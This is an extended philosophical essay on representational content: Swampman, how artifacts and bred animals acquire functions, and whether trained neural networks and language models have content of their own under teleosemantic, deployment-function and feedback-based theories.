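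Papineau writes in a footnote that conscious designers have built many derived systems of representation, such as codes and computer languages, but that original representation needs natural selection as a "blind" designer. Taken strictly, this might make the duplicate's first thoughts derived. But he also treats learning as a form of selection, in which a brain keeps some responses because of their effects, so the duplicate would soon have original representations through learning.

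The planned daughter is not a problem for any of them. Her parents' plans explain why she learned about hearts, but her own brain did the learning, and her thoughts are about hearts in the ordinary way. Her parents intended her to have these beliefs, just as a teacher intends a pupil to learn the capital of France, but in neither case does the intention give the belief its meaning.

Being designed therefore does not, by itself, rule out having content of one's own under any of the four theories. Swampman, whom nobody designed, is at least as much of a problem for Dretske's and Millikan's theories as the duplicate is.

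### Can a mind supply its own history?

Swampman is awkward for any theory that derives content from history. He could look around, walk to the nearest village and ask for a glass of water, and it is hard to believe he would do all this without representing anything. Papineau has given two replies. In 1996 he accepted, like Millikan, that Swampman represents nothing, and argued that we may give up a few intuitions for a good theory, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. In 2001 he argued instead that his theory is an account of what representation is in the actual world, like chemistry's account of what water is. An imaginary being is no more a counterexample to it than an imaginary chemical that behaves like water is to chemistry. He concedes that the theory would be false if a real Swampman appeared, but finds it incredible that anything so complex and useful could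 arise by chance.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski suggests a way for Swampman to acquire content. Demski holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process actually shaped it for a purpose, and structurally optimised if assuming a purpose is a good way to predict its features, whatever its history. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start. But so is a cloud of gas whose particles happen to spell out "1+1=2" for an instant, and it seems strange to say that the gas means anything.

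If meaning requires historical optimisation, neither the gas nor Swampman's first thoughts mean anything. But Demski points out that Swampman's brain would soon begin to adjust his thoughts to fit his surroundings better. Suppose he starts with a state that would normally be a belief that the village is to the north, then sees the village to the south. His brain replaces that state with a new one, which is there because it fits what he saw and so has the required kind of history. The gas disperses before anything like this can happen.

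Lalor made a similar proposal in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998). Lalor requires that the structures underlying a thought continue to exist for the kind of reason that gives them a function. Swampman's brain structures appeared by chance, but something other than chance may explain why they persist. This requirement is weaker than Demski's, since a structure can persist because of what it does without any correction.

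One difficulty is explaining why replacing Swampman's first belief is a correction and not merely a change. For an ordinary person, Millikan can say that the belief-forming mechanisms are supposed to produce true beliefs. Swampman's mechanisms aren't supposed to do anything, so they can't give his beliefs that standard. Garson's theory of competing synapses offers a way round this, because it doesn't require anything to have had a function beforehand. Demski accepts that the proposal isn't available to theories that trace all meaning to evolution. Even if the proposal works, Swampman would acquire content unevenly. His thoughts about the path in front of him would soon have a suitable history, but his thoughts about the moons of Saturn might never get one.

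The survival robot could acquire content in the same way, by revising its maps whenever they lead it astray. But the traveller chose the robot's goals, much as engineers decided that collisions were failures for the warehouse robot, whereas nobody decided that Swampman should want water. The same doubt therefore arises about whether the content of the survival robot's maps is borrowed.

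## How artifacts get their functions

A gauge can inherit its content from its designers only if it also gets its function from them. Searle and Dretske held that people give instruments their functions, but "people" could mean the designer, the factory worker, the owner or the generations who copied the design. Philosophers disagree about which of them matters, and four cases help to separate their views:

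- **The failed prototype.** Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, imagines someone who thinks of a completely new way to open cans and builds the first device of its kind. It doesn't work.
- **The misunderstood copy.** Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, discusses Hilary Kornblith's example of Harry, a factory worker who makes carabiners (the metal clips that climbers use to connect ropes) without knowing what they are for. Suppose he decides that they must be key rings.
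- **The telephone.** Suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone to help people who are hard of hearing, but everyone else uses it to talk over long distances.
- **The pigeon.** Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, imagines breeders who select pigeons with long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make the birds fly faster.

### The maker's intention

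On the simplest account, an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Karen Neander holds that the designer need only believe or hope that the thing will have a certain effect and select it for that purpose. A failed prototype of a can opener is therefore for opening cans, even though it can't open any. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a new function at once, whereas a bird's wing needed a long history of selection to acquire its function.

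The account has to specify whose intention counts. Juvshik points out that "maker" can mean the person who designed a thing, the person who assembled it or the person who directed the assembly. Harry only assembles the carabiners, so if the designer's intention decides their function, they are for connecting ropes, whatever he thinks they are.

The telephone is a harder case, because the account implies that every telephone is a hearing aid. Koslicki rejects the reply that Bell intended only to turn sound into electrical signals, on the grounds that Bell's plan was more specific. The philosopher Simon Evnine suggests that people who deliberately establish a new use for a thing become the makers of a new kind of artifact. Juvshik treats Post-it notes similarly. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong adhesive but produced a weak one, and about ten years later Art Fry put it on the back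 of pieces of paper. Evnine's suggestion preserves the principle that makers decide an artifact's function, but only by counting users as makers when their use catches on.

Some functions don't seem to come from anyone's intention. Griffiths describes toolmakers who try out various shapes over many generations. They copy one shape more than the others because it is better balanced, though none of them realises that this is why it works. The shape's function is to balance the tool, and a badly made copy can fail to do so.

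Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, also objects that it would take something like magic to deposit a maker's goal in an inanimate object. This objection is weaker, because Eaton thinks artifacts get their functions from a history of selection, and that history isn't inside the object either. If an object can have a function because of its relation to past copies, it could also have one because of its relation to a past intention.

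### Preston's two kinds of function and Millikan's answer

Beth Preston argued in 1998 that artifacts have two kinds of function, neither of which depends directly on intentions. An artifact's proper function is a direct proper function in Millikan's sense. For example, a plate's proper function is to hold food, because people kept making plates that did this. Its system function is its current role in a larger system, like the role functions Cummins described. The same plate can catch water under a potted plant.

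Preston accepts that intentions help to bring this about, but argues that they are products of a culture. Only people who already have plates and potted plants will form the intention to put a plate under a plant.

Preston rejects Millikan's derived functions, which a product has because of what its producer was supposed to achieve by making it. In a 2013 passage that Koslicki quotes, Preston argues that theories based on intention can't explain why a designer's intention should count for more than a user's. If the two count equally, every passing use of a plate could become one of its proper functions. Preston concludes that a working prototype has a system function, and that its copies acquire a proper function if people reproduce it because it works. On this view, a new prototype that doesn't work has no function.

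Millikan defended derived functions in a 1999 reply. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga contrasts her position with the view that intended use can give a thing a function. Millikan's definition supports a distinction between designers and users, because it gives derived functions only to things a producer has made. Someone who puts a plate under a plant hasn't made the plate, so the plate's proper function stays the same. The inventor did make the prototype, so, like the pole for the kite, it has a derived function whether or not it works.

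This answers Preston only if making differs from using, and the boundary is not always clear. Juvshik argues that someone who brings driftwood home from the beach to hold bottles has made a wine rack without altering the wood. But even if that case is borderline, the person with the potted plant clearly didn't make the plate. Preston's view also has a drawback. If the failed prototype has no function, an inventor who keeps adjusting it isn't correcting a fault, because it was never supposed to do anything.

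Preston later made an exception for things that people keep reproducing although no copy has ever worked, such as lucky charms. In the 2013 version of the theory, a thing's proper function is the effect that best explains why people use and reproduce things of its type, even if none of them has ever had that effect. This makes it harder to leave people's minds out of the account, since the most obvious reason people keep making lucky charms is that they believe in them. Preston replies that people sometimes keep making such things because of tradition or authority.

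### Plans for using things

An artifact's actual use is a poor guide to its function. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together and three in ten got lost. A fire extinguisher may never put out a fire, and a spoon with a hole in it may be useful only for scrubbing pots, but we still know what each is for.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, appeal instead to use plans. A use plan is a series of actions that someone takes with an object to achieve a goal, such as filling a coffee pot with water and a filter with coffee. On their theory, a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object, relative to a use plan, if the person meets three conditions:

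- The person believes that the object has a certain physical capacity and that the plan works partly because of it.
- The person can justify these beliefs.
- The person has passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held the beliefs.

Someone other than an object's designer can design a plan for using it. The object's function can vary with the plan, as with aspirin, which is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another. Proper use follows a plan that society has made standard, usually because recognised designers created it. The telephone can therefore acquire the function of long-distance conversation. A prototype that fails to open cans can still have the function of opening them if its inventor had good reason to expect it to work.

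As Artiga notes, however, this theory primarily explains when people are justified in ascribing functions to things, not when things have them. A theory of content needs to explain when things have functions, because people can be justified in trusting an instrument whose reading is false.

### Copying and selection

Eaton holds that artifacts get their functions from selection, much as hearts do, and uses domestic animals to connect the two. Breeders first selected basset hounds for long ears because the ears trap scent, which helps the dogs track small game. Few Americans hunt with bassets now, and the ears' function has changed: breeders keep them long because people find them cute. Similarly, Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as a device for tasks such as dictation, but manufacturers reproduced the versions that played music well.

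This account takes authority away from the designer but still gives people's purposes a role. Eaton counts an artifact as successful when some members of society value what it does, so a fuel gauge would still get its function from people who wanted to know how much fuel they had. The well-balanced tool is a better example of a function that nobody represented, though even there people wanted a tool that worked and were unaware only of how its shape helped.

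Selection also doesn't easily explain how things that have never worked can have functions. Griffiths considers the tapered tail of an old racing car, which designers added to reduce drag on the basis of a false theory. He argues that designers select among imagined alternatives in an imagined environment, where the tail did reduce drag. This gives failed prototypes a function, but only by making it depend on the designer's thoughts again.

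Griffiths distinguishes two functions of the pigeon's long tail. Its artifact function is to make the bird faster, because that is why the breeders chose it. Its biological function must be an effect it really has, which here is fooling the breeders.

*Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* criticises the comparison with biology more generally. It argues that selection doesn't pick out functions correctly and that fitness has no cultural equivalent, and it recommends studying how people reproduce and use things instead. An example of Artiga's supports the point about selection. An umbrella would still be for keeping off rain if it were the only model on the market and no other type had ever existed, because its function in this case depends on why people copied it rather than on whether it beat any rivals.

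### Artiga's dual-aspect theory

Artiga combines intention with reproduction. An effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if it meets two conditions:

1. People have reproduced things of that type partly because they had the effect.
2. Someone with control over the thing designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect.

Driving nails meets both conditions for being a hammer's function, because people intend hammers to do it and it explains why they keep making hammers. An effect that meets only one condition is still a function, but a marginal one. An amulet has its function only because people intend it to ward off evil. A totem pole may strengthen a group's identity without anyone intending this, and it has that function because the effect explains why people keep making totem poles. The control condition excludes idle thoughts, so nobody can make the Eiffel Tower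 a bird's nest just by deciding that this is what it is for.

Artiga thinks this is simpler than Millikan's theory, which gives an ordinary umbrella both a direct and a derived function of keeping off rain. But Millikan's theory explains why the two functions usually coincide, since people normally intend to make umbrellas that do what earlier umbrellas did. Artiga's grading is also of limited help when intention and reproduction conflict, because ranking one function as paradigmatic and another as marginal doesn't settle which of them determines whether a reading is false.

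### How makers can fail

Amie Thomasson argues that someone who invents a new kind of artifact can't be mistaken about what it takes to belong to that kind, just as parents can't be mistaken about the name they give their child. Koslicki thinks makers have less authority. Suppose someone hangs a pen near a window and declares, "Let this be a thermometer!" The attempt fails, and the object is still a pen rather than a defective thermometer.

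Koslicki wants a theory that pays more attention to what objects can do, including what they could do after repairs. The failed prototype might count as a can opener because some adjustment would let it open cans in the new way. Koslicki admits that such a theory still has to separate a thing's function from the other things it could do. A screwdriver can also serve as a weapon.

Koslicki also argues that makers and users can all be wrong about an artifact. If there are no evil spirits, amulets can't ward them off and are perhaps just jewellery. Artiga would disagree, at least about their function. When scientists say that an extremely diluted homeopathic remedy doesn't work, they assume it is supposed to treat something. Similarly, if an amulet were only jewellery, it wouldn't be failing at anything. Koslicki's argument is more convincing about what kind of thing an object is. Artiga treats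 that as a separate question, since a coin used as a screwdriver is still a coin.

Makers' authority over content is limited too. Even if someone could give the pen the job of showing the temperature, the pen, like the toymaker's painted needle, would carry no information about it.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each account implies about the four cases. Several entries are inferences from the theories, since few of these philosophers discuss all four.

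| Account | Failed prototype | Harry's carabiner | Telephone | Pigeon's long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | Opening cans | Connecting ropes, if the designer's intention counts | Helping people hear | Speed |
| Preston | None | Connecting ropes | Long-distance conversation | Speed, on the 2013 version |
| Millikan | Opening cans (derived) | Connecting ropes (direct) | Bell's own device: helping people hear (derived). Later copies: long-distance conversation (direct) | Speed (derived); pleasing breeders (direct) |
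| Houkes and Vermaas | Opening cans, if the inventor had good reason to expect success | Connecting ropes | Long-distance conversation | Speed, if the breeders had good reason to believe in it |
| Griffiths | Opening cans | Connecting ropes | Long-distance conversation | Speed (artifact function); fooling breeders (biological function) |
| Eaton | None | Connecting ropes | Long-distance conversation | Some effect it really has, such as pleasing breeders |
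| Artiga | Opening cans (marginal) | Connecting ropes (paradigm) | Long-distance conversation (paradigm) | Speed (marginal) |

### What follows for a gauge

Suppose the failed prototype is a new type of fuel gauge whose needle has never had any connection with the fuel. If the maker's intention gives the gauge a function, it can misrepresent the fuel level from the start. If it has no function, as Preston's and Eaton's accounts imply, the position of its needle is neither true nor false. Dretske's theory also suggests that the gauge has no reading, because, like the pen, it carries no information about what it is supposed to show.

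Harry's case is easier. A worker who thinks fuel gauges are clocks still makes gauges that represent fuel, so whoever assembles a device doesn't need to understand its content, as long as that content comes from the designer or from earlier copies.

The telephone corresponds to a gauge whose owner uses it to show something its maker did not plan. Suppose a climber uses an ordinary barometer to measure height, since air pressure falls as one goes up. Overnight a storm approaches, the pressure drops and the needle moves, although the climber hasn't left the hut. If the needle represents pressure, the reading is true and the climber has drawn a false conclusion from it. If it represents height, the reading is false. The accounts differ over which is right:

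- If the maker's intention decides, the needle represents pressure.
- On Preston's account, showing height is only a system function. It carries no standard of failure, so it can't make the reading false.
- On Millikan's account, the climber's use alone changes nothing. But if the climber makes a new dial marked in metres, the dial is a product with a derived function, and its readings can be false.
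- If an established use plan decides, the needle can represent height once measuring height has become a standard use of barometers.
- On Eaton's account, the needle represents pressure until people start reproducing barometers because they show height.
- On Artiga's account, the barometer has a paradigm function of showing pressure and a marginal function of showing height, so the same needle position can be true relative to one and false relative to the other.

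A bred animal can serve as a gauge too. Pointers are dogs that freeze facing hidden game, and breeders strengthened this habit because it helps hunters. If a dog points at an empty bush, it misleads the hunter, and this counts as a mistake at least partly because of the breeders' purposes. But the dog also has senses that evolved before anyone bred dogs, and it learns from its own experience. On Millikan's and Dretske's theories, its perceptions can therefore have content that doesn't come from the breeders.

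## Whether designers' intentions give functions to the parts of a trained network

The engineer who designs a fuel gauge has a job in mind for each part. The makers of a neural network choose its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and how to train it, but gradient descent sets its parameters, or weights.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that networks "aren't built; they're grown". *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training algorithm from the network it produces. Students on a first machine-learning course often write the algorithm themselves, and nothing about it is mysterious, but nobody can survey all the factors that govern what the trained network does.

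If anything inside a network has content, it is probably a pattern of activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as it processes a particular text. Engineers often don't know what a given pattern does, or even which patterns to ask about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single neuron often has no one job, so a network's working parts are harder to identify than the float and arm of a gauge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that researchers look for jobs nobody assigned. They either divide the network into components and look for what each one does, or start from a concept and look for a component that matches it.

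If content requires a function, and an artifact's functions come from intentions, then a part of a trained network that nobody had any intention about has no function and represents nothing. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a machine inherits its content from its designers' intentions. The network as a whole could still be a tool with a purpose, and its output could still have borrowed meaning, as printed words do.

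### Butlin on chatbots and GPT-3

Butlin suggested a way round the difficulty in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), which appeared before ChatGPT existed. The paper asks whether a machine could have the concepts it would need to understand a sentence such as "I have a rash". One of its examples is a medical triage chatbot, which would discuss patients' symptoms with them and advise them what to do. The London company Babylon Health seemed to be planning one, though its product at the time only asked multiple-choice questions. The other example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which engineers had trained on hundreds of billions of words to predict the next word. The argument runs as follows:

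1. A descriptive representation has, roughly, the function of conveying or storing information about how things are. The sentence "My skin is red" can do this only when the speaker's skin is red, which is why it is true only then.
2. The functions of a system's parts flow from the function of the whole. The parts carry information about certain conditions because this helps the system to behave as it is supposed to.
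3. So what the parts represent depends on what matters to the system's task.
4. A triage chatbot's task is to reach a likely diagnosis and recommend suitable action. By far the likeliest way to do this is to build up a record of the patient's condition, for example that there is a red patch on the calf and that the patient lives in the tropics. If the record is wrong, the advice will probably be wrong too. So the chatbot would represent rashes.
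5. GPT-3's task is to continue a text in a probable way. For this it needs to represent which words have appeared, in what order, and what tends to follow them. So it represents the word "rash" but not rashes.

Butlin infers the likely content of the parts from what the whole system's task demands. This requires only that engineers give the system that task, not that they know about its parts.

GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, and got 64.3% right on a test called TriviaQA without seeing any sample answers first. Butlin argues that a model could say who was king of England before John without representing kings, because facts about the world leave traces in word sequences. On this account, GPT-3 may represent only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. As support, Butlin says one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions.

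On Butlin's account, people's use of GPT-3 to answer questions did not by itself give it the kind of function that fixes content about the world. Butlin distinguishes two kinds of artifact function. A proper function is something the maker intended the artifact to do, where that intention guided its production or modification and so helped to give it the properties it has. (Millikan's use of the term is broader, since a copied tool can have a direct proper function that no maker had in mind.) An "expedient" function is a use that did not influence the artifact's form, such as keeping pencils in a mug. Butlin holds that only proper functions fix content, because when we explain what a system does by what its states represent, we are pointing to a disposition that some earlier process of selection shaped, and a new use has not yet shaped the system's dispositions.

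The step about GPT-3 is the most doubtful. "Continue the text" specifies a task but not how the network performs it. If a story mentions that a boy's blotches came off with soap, a model might predict the nurse's next words better by keeping track of whether the boy is ill. By Butlin's own principle, the model could then represent more than words. Iwan Williams (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Relations among a model's internal states might mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground, and this might be part of what gives the states their content. Williams thinks that a model trained only on text could meet the requirements, but that one would first have to rule out more deflationary readings of its states. So what GPT-3 represented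 depends on how it worked as well as on its function.

Even if Butlin's verdict on GPT-3 is right, it doesn't apply to the models people use now. After training a model to predict text, developers train it to answer correctly and to complete tasks on a computer. These aims change the weights, so by Butlin's test they give the model proper functions beyond producing likely text. In this respect, current models are closer to the imagined triage chatbot than to GPT-3.

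Some parts of the network may do exactly what they did before the later training, and it is unclear whether a purpose has influenced the form of parts that the training left unchanged. A company can also set up a triage service simply by writing instructions for an existing model, without changing its weights. Triage is then a proper function if the company has made a new artifact out of the model and the instructions, but if the company is only using the model, triage is an expedient function and fixes no content. The driftwood wine rack raised the same doubt, but little depended on the answer there, while here it determines whether anything in the network represents a patient's rash.

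### Parts that nobody has thought about

Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, the reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. The designer of a fuel gauge believes that the float will follow the level of the petrol and intends it to do so, but nobody has a comparable belief about a pattern of activity halfway through a network. Houkes and Vermaas's theory of use plans suggests the same conclusion, since it also requires beliefs about what an object can do.

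An engineer's blanket intention that every part should do whatever the task requires would not solve this problem, because it assigns no part a particular job. To find out what a given part is for, we would still have to look at what the task requires and what the part supplies.

Requiring beliefs also has the awkward result that a part could gain a function merely because a researcher found out what it does, even though nothing in the network or its use had changed. Hurshman might answer that discovery isn't enough and that someone has to use the part, for instance by building an alarm that goes off when the pattern appears. The pattern would then become an instrument, like the needle of a gauge.

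*Doing without etiological functions* agrees that engineers don't know what the parts do but denies that this matters. It proposes what it calls deployment functions, at two levels:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design it, deploy it or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

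A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if engineers trained it only to predict the next word. Butlin calls this an expedient function, and it is enough for the chatbot's parts to have functions too. People's intentions concern only the whole system, and how the system works determines what each part is for.

The paper's main example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans had no conception of such structures, but the paper argues that forming them was the minerals' function, because this is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted, a material that would survive in the sea.

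The example is persuasive against the demand that makers know about the parts, but it is less clear that it favours intentions over selection. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbour walls had lasted, the plates help to explain why people made more of the concrete. A selection theorist can then say that this gives the plates a function, as with the shape of Griffiths's well-balanced tool. The first wall made this way is a better test. It had no predecessors, but its builders meant it to stand in the sea, and the plates helped it do so. Anyone who thinks those plates already had a function has some reason to trace it to the builders' purpose.

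The paper sets three requirements for an account of functions that explains content in AI systems. The account must supply a standard that parts can fail to meet, which Cummins's role functions do not. It must also allow for misrepresentation and fit what interpretability researchers are trying to explain. The paper grants that functions from a network's training history meet the first two requirements, but argues that only deployment functions meet the third. Researchers want to predict failures and make models serve people better, so they care about how a part contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, regardless of what training shaped it to do.

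Because the account doesn't depend on training, it also avoids the problem that Swampman poses for theories based on history. If a random-number generator happened to produce the weights of a working triage chatbot, the chatbot's parts would have deployment functions as soon as a clinic put it to use.

### A single feature

Suppose that a clinic uses a language model for triage. A pattern of activity in the model, R, grows strong when a patient describes a rash, even if the patient writes "itchy red blotches" and never uses the word "rash". This shows that R carries information. For R to be a representation, *Representation in large language models* (2025) also requires that the wider system use the information to behave reliably and that R play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

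Researchers can test R's causal role by changing R directly. Suppose that when they suppress R, the chatbot stops asking about skin and misses illnesses it would otherwise have caught. Suppose also that when they boost R during a conversation about a sore knee, the chatbot asks whether the spots itch. If so, R contributes to triage by carrying the information that the patient has a rash. On the deployment account, that was R's function before any researcher noticed it.

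Now a patient reports red blotches on his calf, not realising that they are ink from a leaking pen. R grows strong, as it would for a real rash, and so misrepresents his condition. Nothing in the network is defective, just as nothing is defective in the working fuel gauge that misreads on a steep hill. R would be malfunctioning if someone corrupted the weights so that it stayed weak whatever patients wrote.

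The definition of a component's function does not fit the corrupted version well. It gives R a function if R contributes to triage by carrying information about rashes, and the corrupted R no longer contributes anything. Read strictly, the definition implies that R loses its function when it breaks, so the corrupted R has no function that it could fail to perform. The paper also refers to a part's "characteristic" contribution, which suggests defining R's function as what R normally does, either in this copy of the model or in others.

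That covers breakdowns, but not a part that has never worked in any copy. A failed prototype of a fuel gauge can have a function because its inventor had a plan for it, but nobody had a plan for R.

### When the same weights get a new job

Suppose the clinic drops the service and other customers take over the model without changing its weights. They feed it the sentence about itchy red blotches, and every number in the network is the same as before. On the deployment account, R may now represent something else.

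| Use of the model | What R helps it to do | What R represents | Is that so in the ink case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Give the patient suitable advice | The patient has a rash | No |
| Sorting a clinic's post | Send messages to the right desk | The message describes a rash | Yes |
| Helping a novelist | Keep the plot consistent | A character has a rash | It depends on the story |

Dennett's coin detector changed its content in the same way when it moved to Panama, and he thought this acceptable. Every theory that appeals to history implies that two physically identical states can differ in what they represent, so this is not in itself an objection. *Representation in large language models* makes a similar point with a realistic sculpture, which can represent in a gallery but plays no representational role when someone uses it as a paperweight. Redeployment is unusual because a company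 can give a model a new task just by signing a contract, whereas breeders needed generations to give the pigeon its long tail.

A new task changes R's content only if it makes a different condition matter. Suppose a fraudster uses the triage model to sell useless creams to people with rashes. The model's advice is now meant to mislead, but the scheme still depends on picking out people with rashes, so R still represents what it did in the clinic.

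Conflicting purposes are harder to deal with. Under the definition, the purposes of designers, deployers and users can all give R functions. A developer may design a model as a general assistant, a clinic may deploy it for triage, and a visitor may type in invented symptoms to get material for a comedy sketch. R then has several functions in one conversation, and the same activity can be false relative to the clinic's purpose but acceptable relative to the visitor's. Ranking the purposes would require an answer to Preston's question of why a designer's intention should count for more than a user's.

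Butlin's reason for excluding expedient functions also applies here. R leads to questions about skin because of training, which ended before the clinic became a customer, so the clinic's purpose can't explain why R has this effect. Content that changes while the processing stays the same is like the meaning of the figures in Dretske's spreadsheet, which makes no difference to the sums. A defender of deployment functions can reply that content instead explains why triage goes well when R matches the patient's condition and badly when it doesn't, which is what someone trying to fix the chatbot wants to know.

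This is a fair reply for a model with a settled use. But people also examine models to find out how they might behave in uses nobody has planned. For that they need a description that stays the same when the use changes, so a label for R that may stop applying with the next customer is of limited help.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes that, at least in some cases, a state's causal role in a suitable model of the computation captures its content. One example is a small circuit that compares shapes. To test whether the circuit represents the first two shapes as the same, one forces it into the state that would represent sameness. If the two inputs already match, this changes nothing. Forcing the opposite state overrides those inputs, and the output changes as one would predict from the remaining inputs. The test does not depend on who is using the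 circuit or why.

But a causal role, like a function in Cummins's sense, does not by itself determine what counts as failure. R's causal role could instead supply a description that holds for every customer, while deployment determines when R is in error. That seems the most sensible way to keep the deployment account usable for research. It also means conceding that R is about the patient's skin, rather than the patient's message, only because of what the clinic wants.

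### Whether the content could be the system's own

The content that R gets from deployment derives from people's purposes, since R has its function only because people had a purpose for the whole chatbot. This is so even though none of them had thought about R, just as the total an adding machine prints gets its meaning from people's purposes even if nobody had thought of that total.

Such content doesn't look intrinsic either. Suppose the clinic closes and everyone forgets about the model, but a server goes on running it on old messages. R still responds to every mention of blotches, though the patients' rashes no longer matter to anyone's use of the model. A defender could say that R keeps its function because of the original design, as the definition allows. But this helps only if the designers meant the model for triage, and it gives up the emphasis on current use that was supposed to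 make deployment functions better than historical ones. Butlin's proper functions have an advantage here because they come from past intentions that shaped the network. The content they fix could therefore outlast everyone who knew of it, as it does when the robot outlives its makers.

The definition mentions "agents" rather than people, so if a model deploys a copy of itself to check a patient's symptoms, the copy's states might get their functions from the first model's purpose. But the first model can pass on a purpose only if it has one, and if its own states get their content from deployment, that purpose also traces back to people.

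The LessWrong essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues that a device's compensating mechanisms imply a standard of correctness, even though designers may also decide what counts as an incorrect state. These mechanisms work together to keep the device referring to the same thing, and when they fail, the device is broken or fooled. Suppose the chatbot always asks whether the blotches wash off, and R fades when the patient says they do. The network then has its own way of telling ink from a rash. If it still asks the question when a novelist uses it, there is some reason to say that R has kept its content.

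This is more promising than deployment as a source of content that belongs to the system, but it faces the problem that arose with Swampman's beliefs about the village. R's fading is a correction, rather than just a change, only if the mechanism behind it is supposed to keep R in line with rashes. If the mechanism is supposed to do this because the clinic wants good advice, then the standard is the clinic's. For the standard to be the network's own, the mechanism would need a function from some other source, most likely the training that produced it.

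## Whether training gives a network functions of its own

Dretske held that learning can give an animal's inner state a function that nobody assigned to it. A network also learns, but people choose what its training rewards. Whether training gives the network functions of its own depends on whether feedback can create a function at all and, if so, whether it matters who set up the feedback.

### Functions from feedback

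Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that feedback can create functions without natural selection. In one kind of experiment, a volunteer learns to press F on a keyboard for one image and J for another, and correct presses earn points that are later worth money. After training, the volunteer presses F for the first image because doing so earned points. There must be some further reason why people will work for money, but Shea thinks we can leave it out, because the recent feedback explains the behaviour and that is enough to give it a function.

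The functions that matter for representation are what Shea calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, for example from many starting points and despite disturbances.
2. Either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or the outcome has been "stabilised". Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback. In an organism, an outcome can also become stabilised by helping the individual to stay alive.

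A simple machine can meet both conditions by learning. Shea describes a device that moves along a line and stops at a place set by a stored number. At first the number changes at random from time to time. Once the device happens to stop at a power source and recharge, the number stays fixed, and the device then returns to the power source from anywhere on the line. Reaching the power source is now one of its functions. Another internal quantity correlates with the device's distance from the power source, and this correlation explains how the device gets there, so the quantity represents that distance. If noise disturbs the quantity and the device stops in the wrong place, the quantity has misrepresented the distance.

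Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that this helps with language models, which have no evolutionary history. But Shea sets designed functions apart from the others because they depend on the designer's thoughts, and so can't explain where underived content comes from. A trained network could have functions of both kinds, since engineers design it to produce certain outcomes and feedback then stabilises some of them.

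A network is also very different from Shea's best cases, such as finding food, where evolution, learning and survival all favour the same outcome. It is more like a rat that has learned to press a lever that electrically stimulates its brain's reward centres. Pressing the lever doesn't help the rat survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage, so its function comes from learning alone. Shea calls such cases marginal but thinks the content they produce is genuine.

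### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use theories of this kind to argue that language models can represent the world. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Their question is whether these vectors can be about dogs or uranium, and not just about text, without anyone interpreting them. According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

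1. The state carries information about that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easier to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their writing carries information about it. A model gets this information indirectly, but most people have also learned about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written. Iwan Williams raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, fictional or in the future, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This would defeat the argument if a state had to indicate its object in Dretske's strict sense. It is less serious if the state only has to carry some information and its function determines what the state is about.

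For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. An ultimate function can concern the world, as when a model predicts words in order to give a correct answer. They then look at what each stage of training could contribute.

Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a late stage in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges always choose the answer with fewer factual errors, training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately, because those states carry information about the facts. The states thereby acquire a standard of success that depends on how the world is, even if the model still makes mistakes. An earlier stage, in which the model learns from sample instructions and good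 responses, might do something similar, since success in carrying out an instruction often depends on facts about the world.

They are less confident about pretraining. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent. When researchers altered these states to change the owner of a disc, the network's predictions changed to match the new position.

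The experiment shows that the network uses its record of the position. But the rules of the game and the earlier moves determine the position, so one could also describe this record as a summary of the text so far. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are unusually favourable cases because their rules are fixed, and they expect pretraining to produce states about the world only in limited areas.

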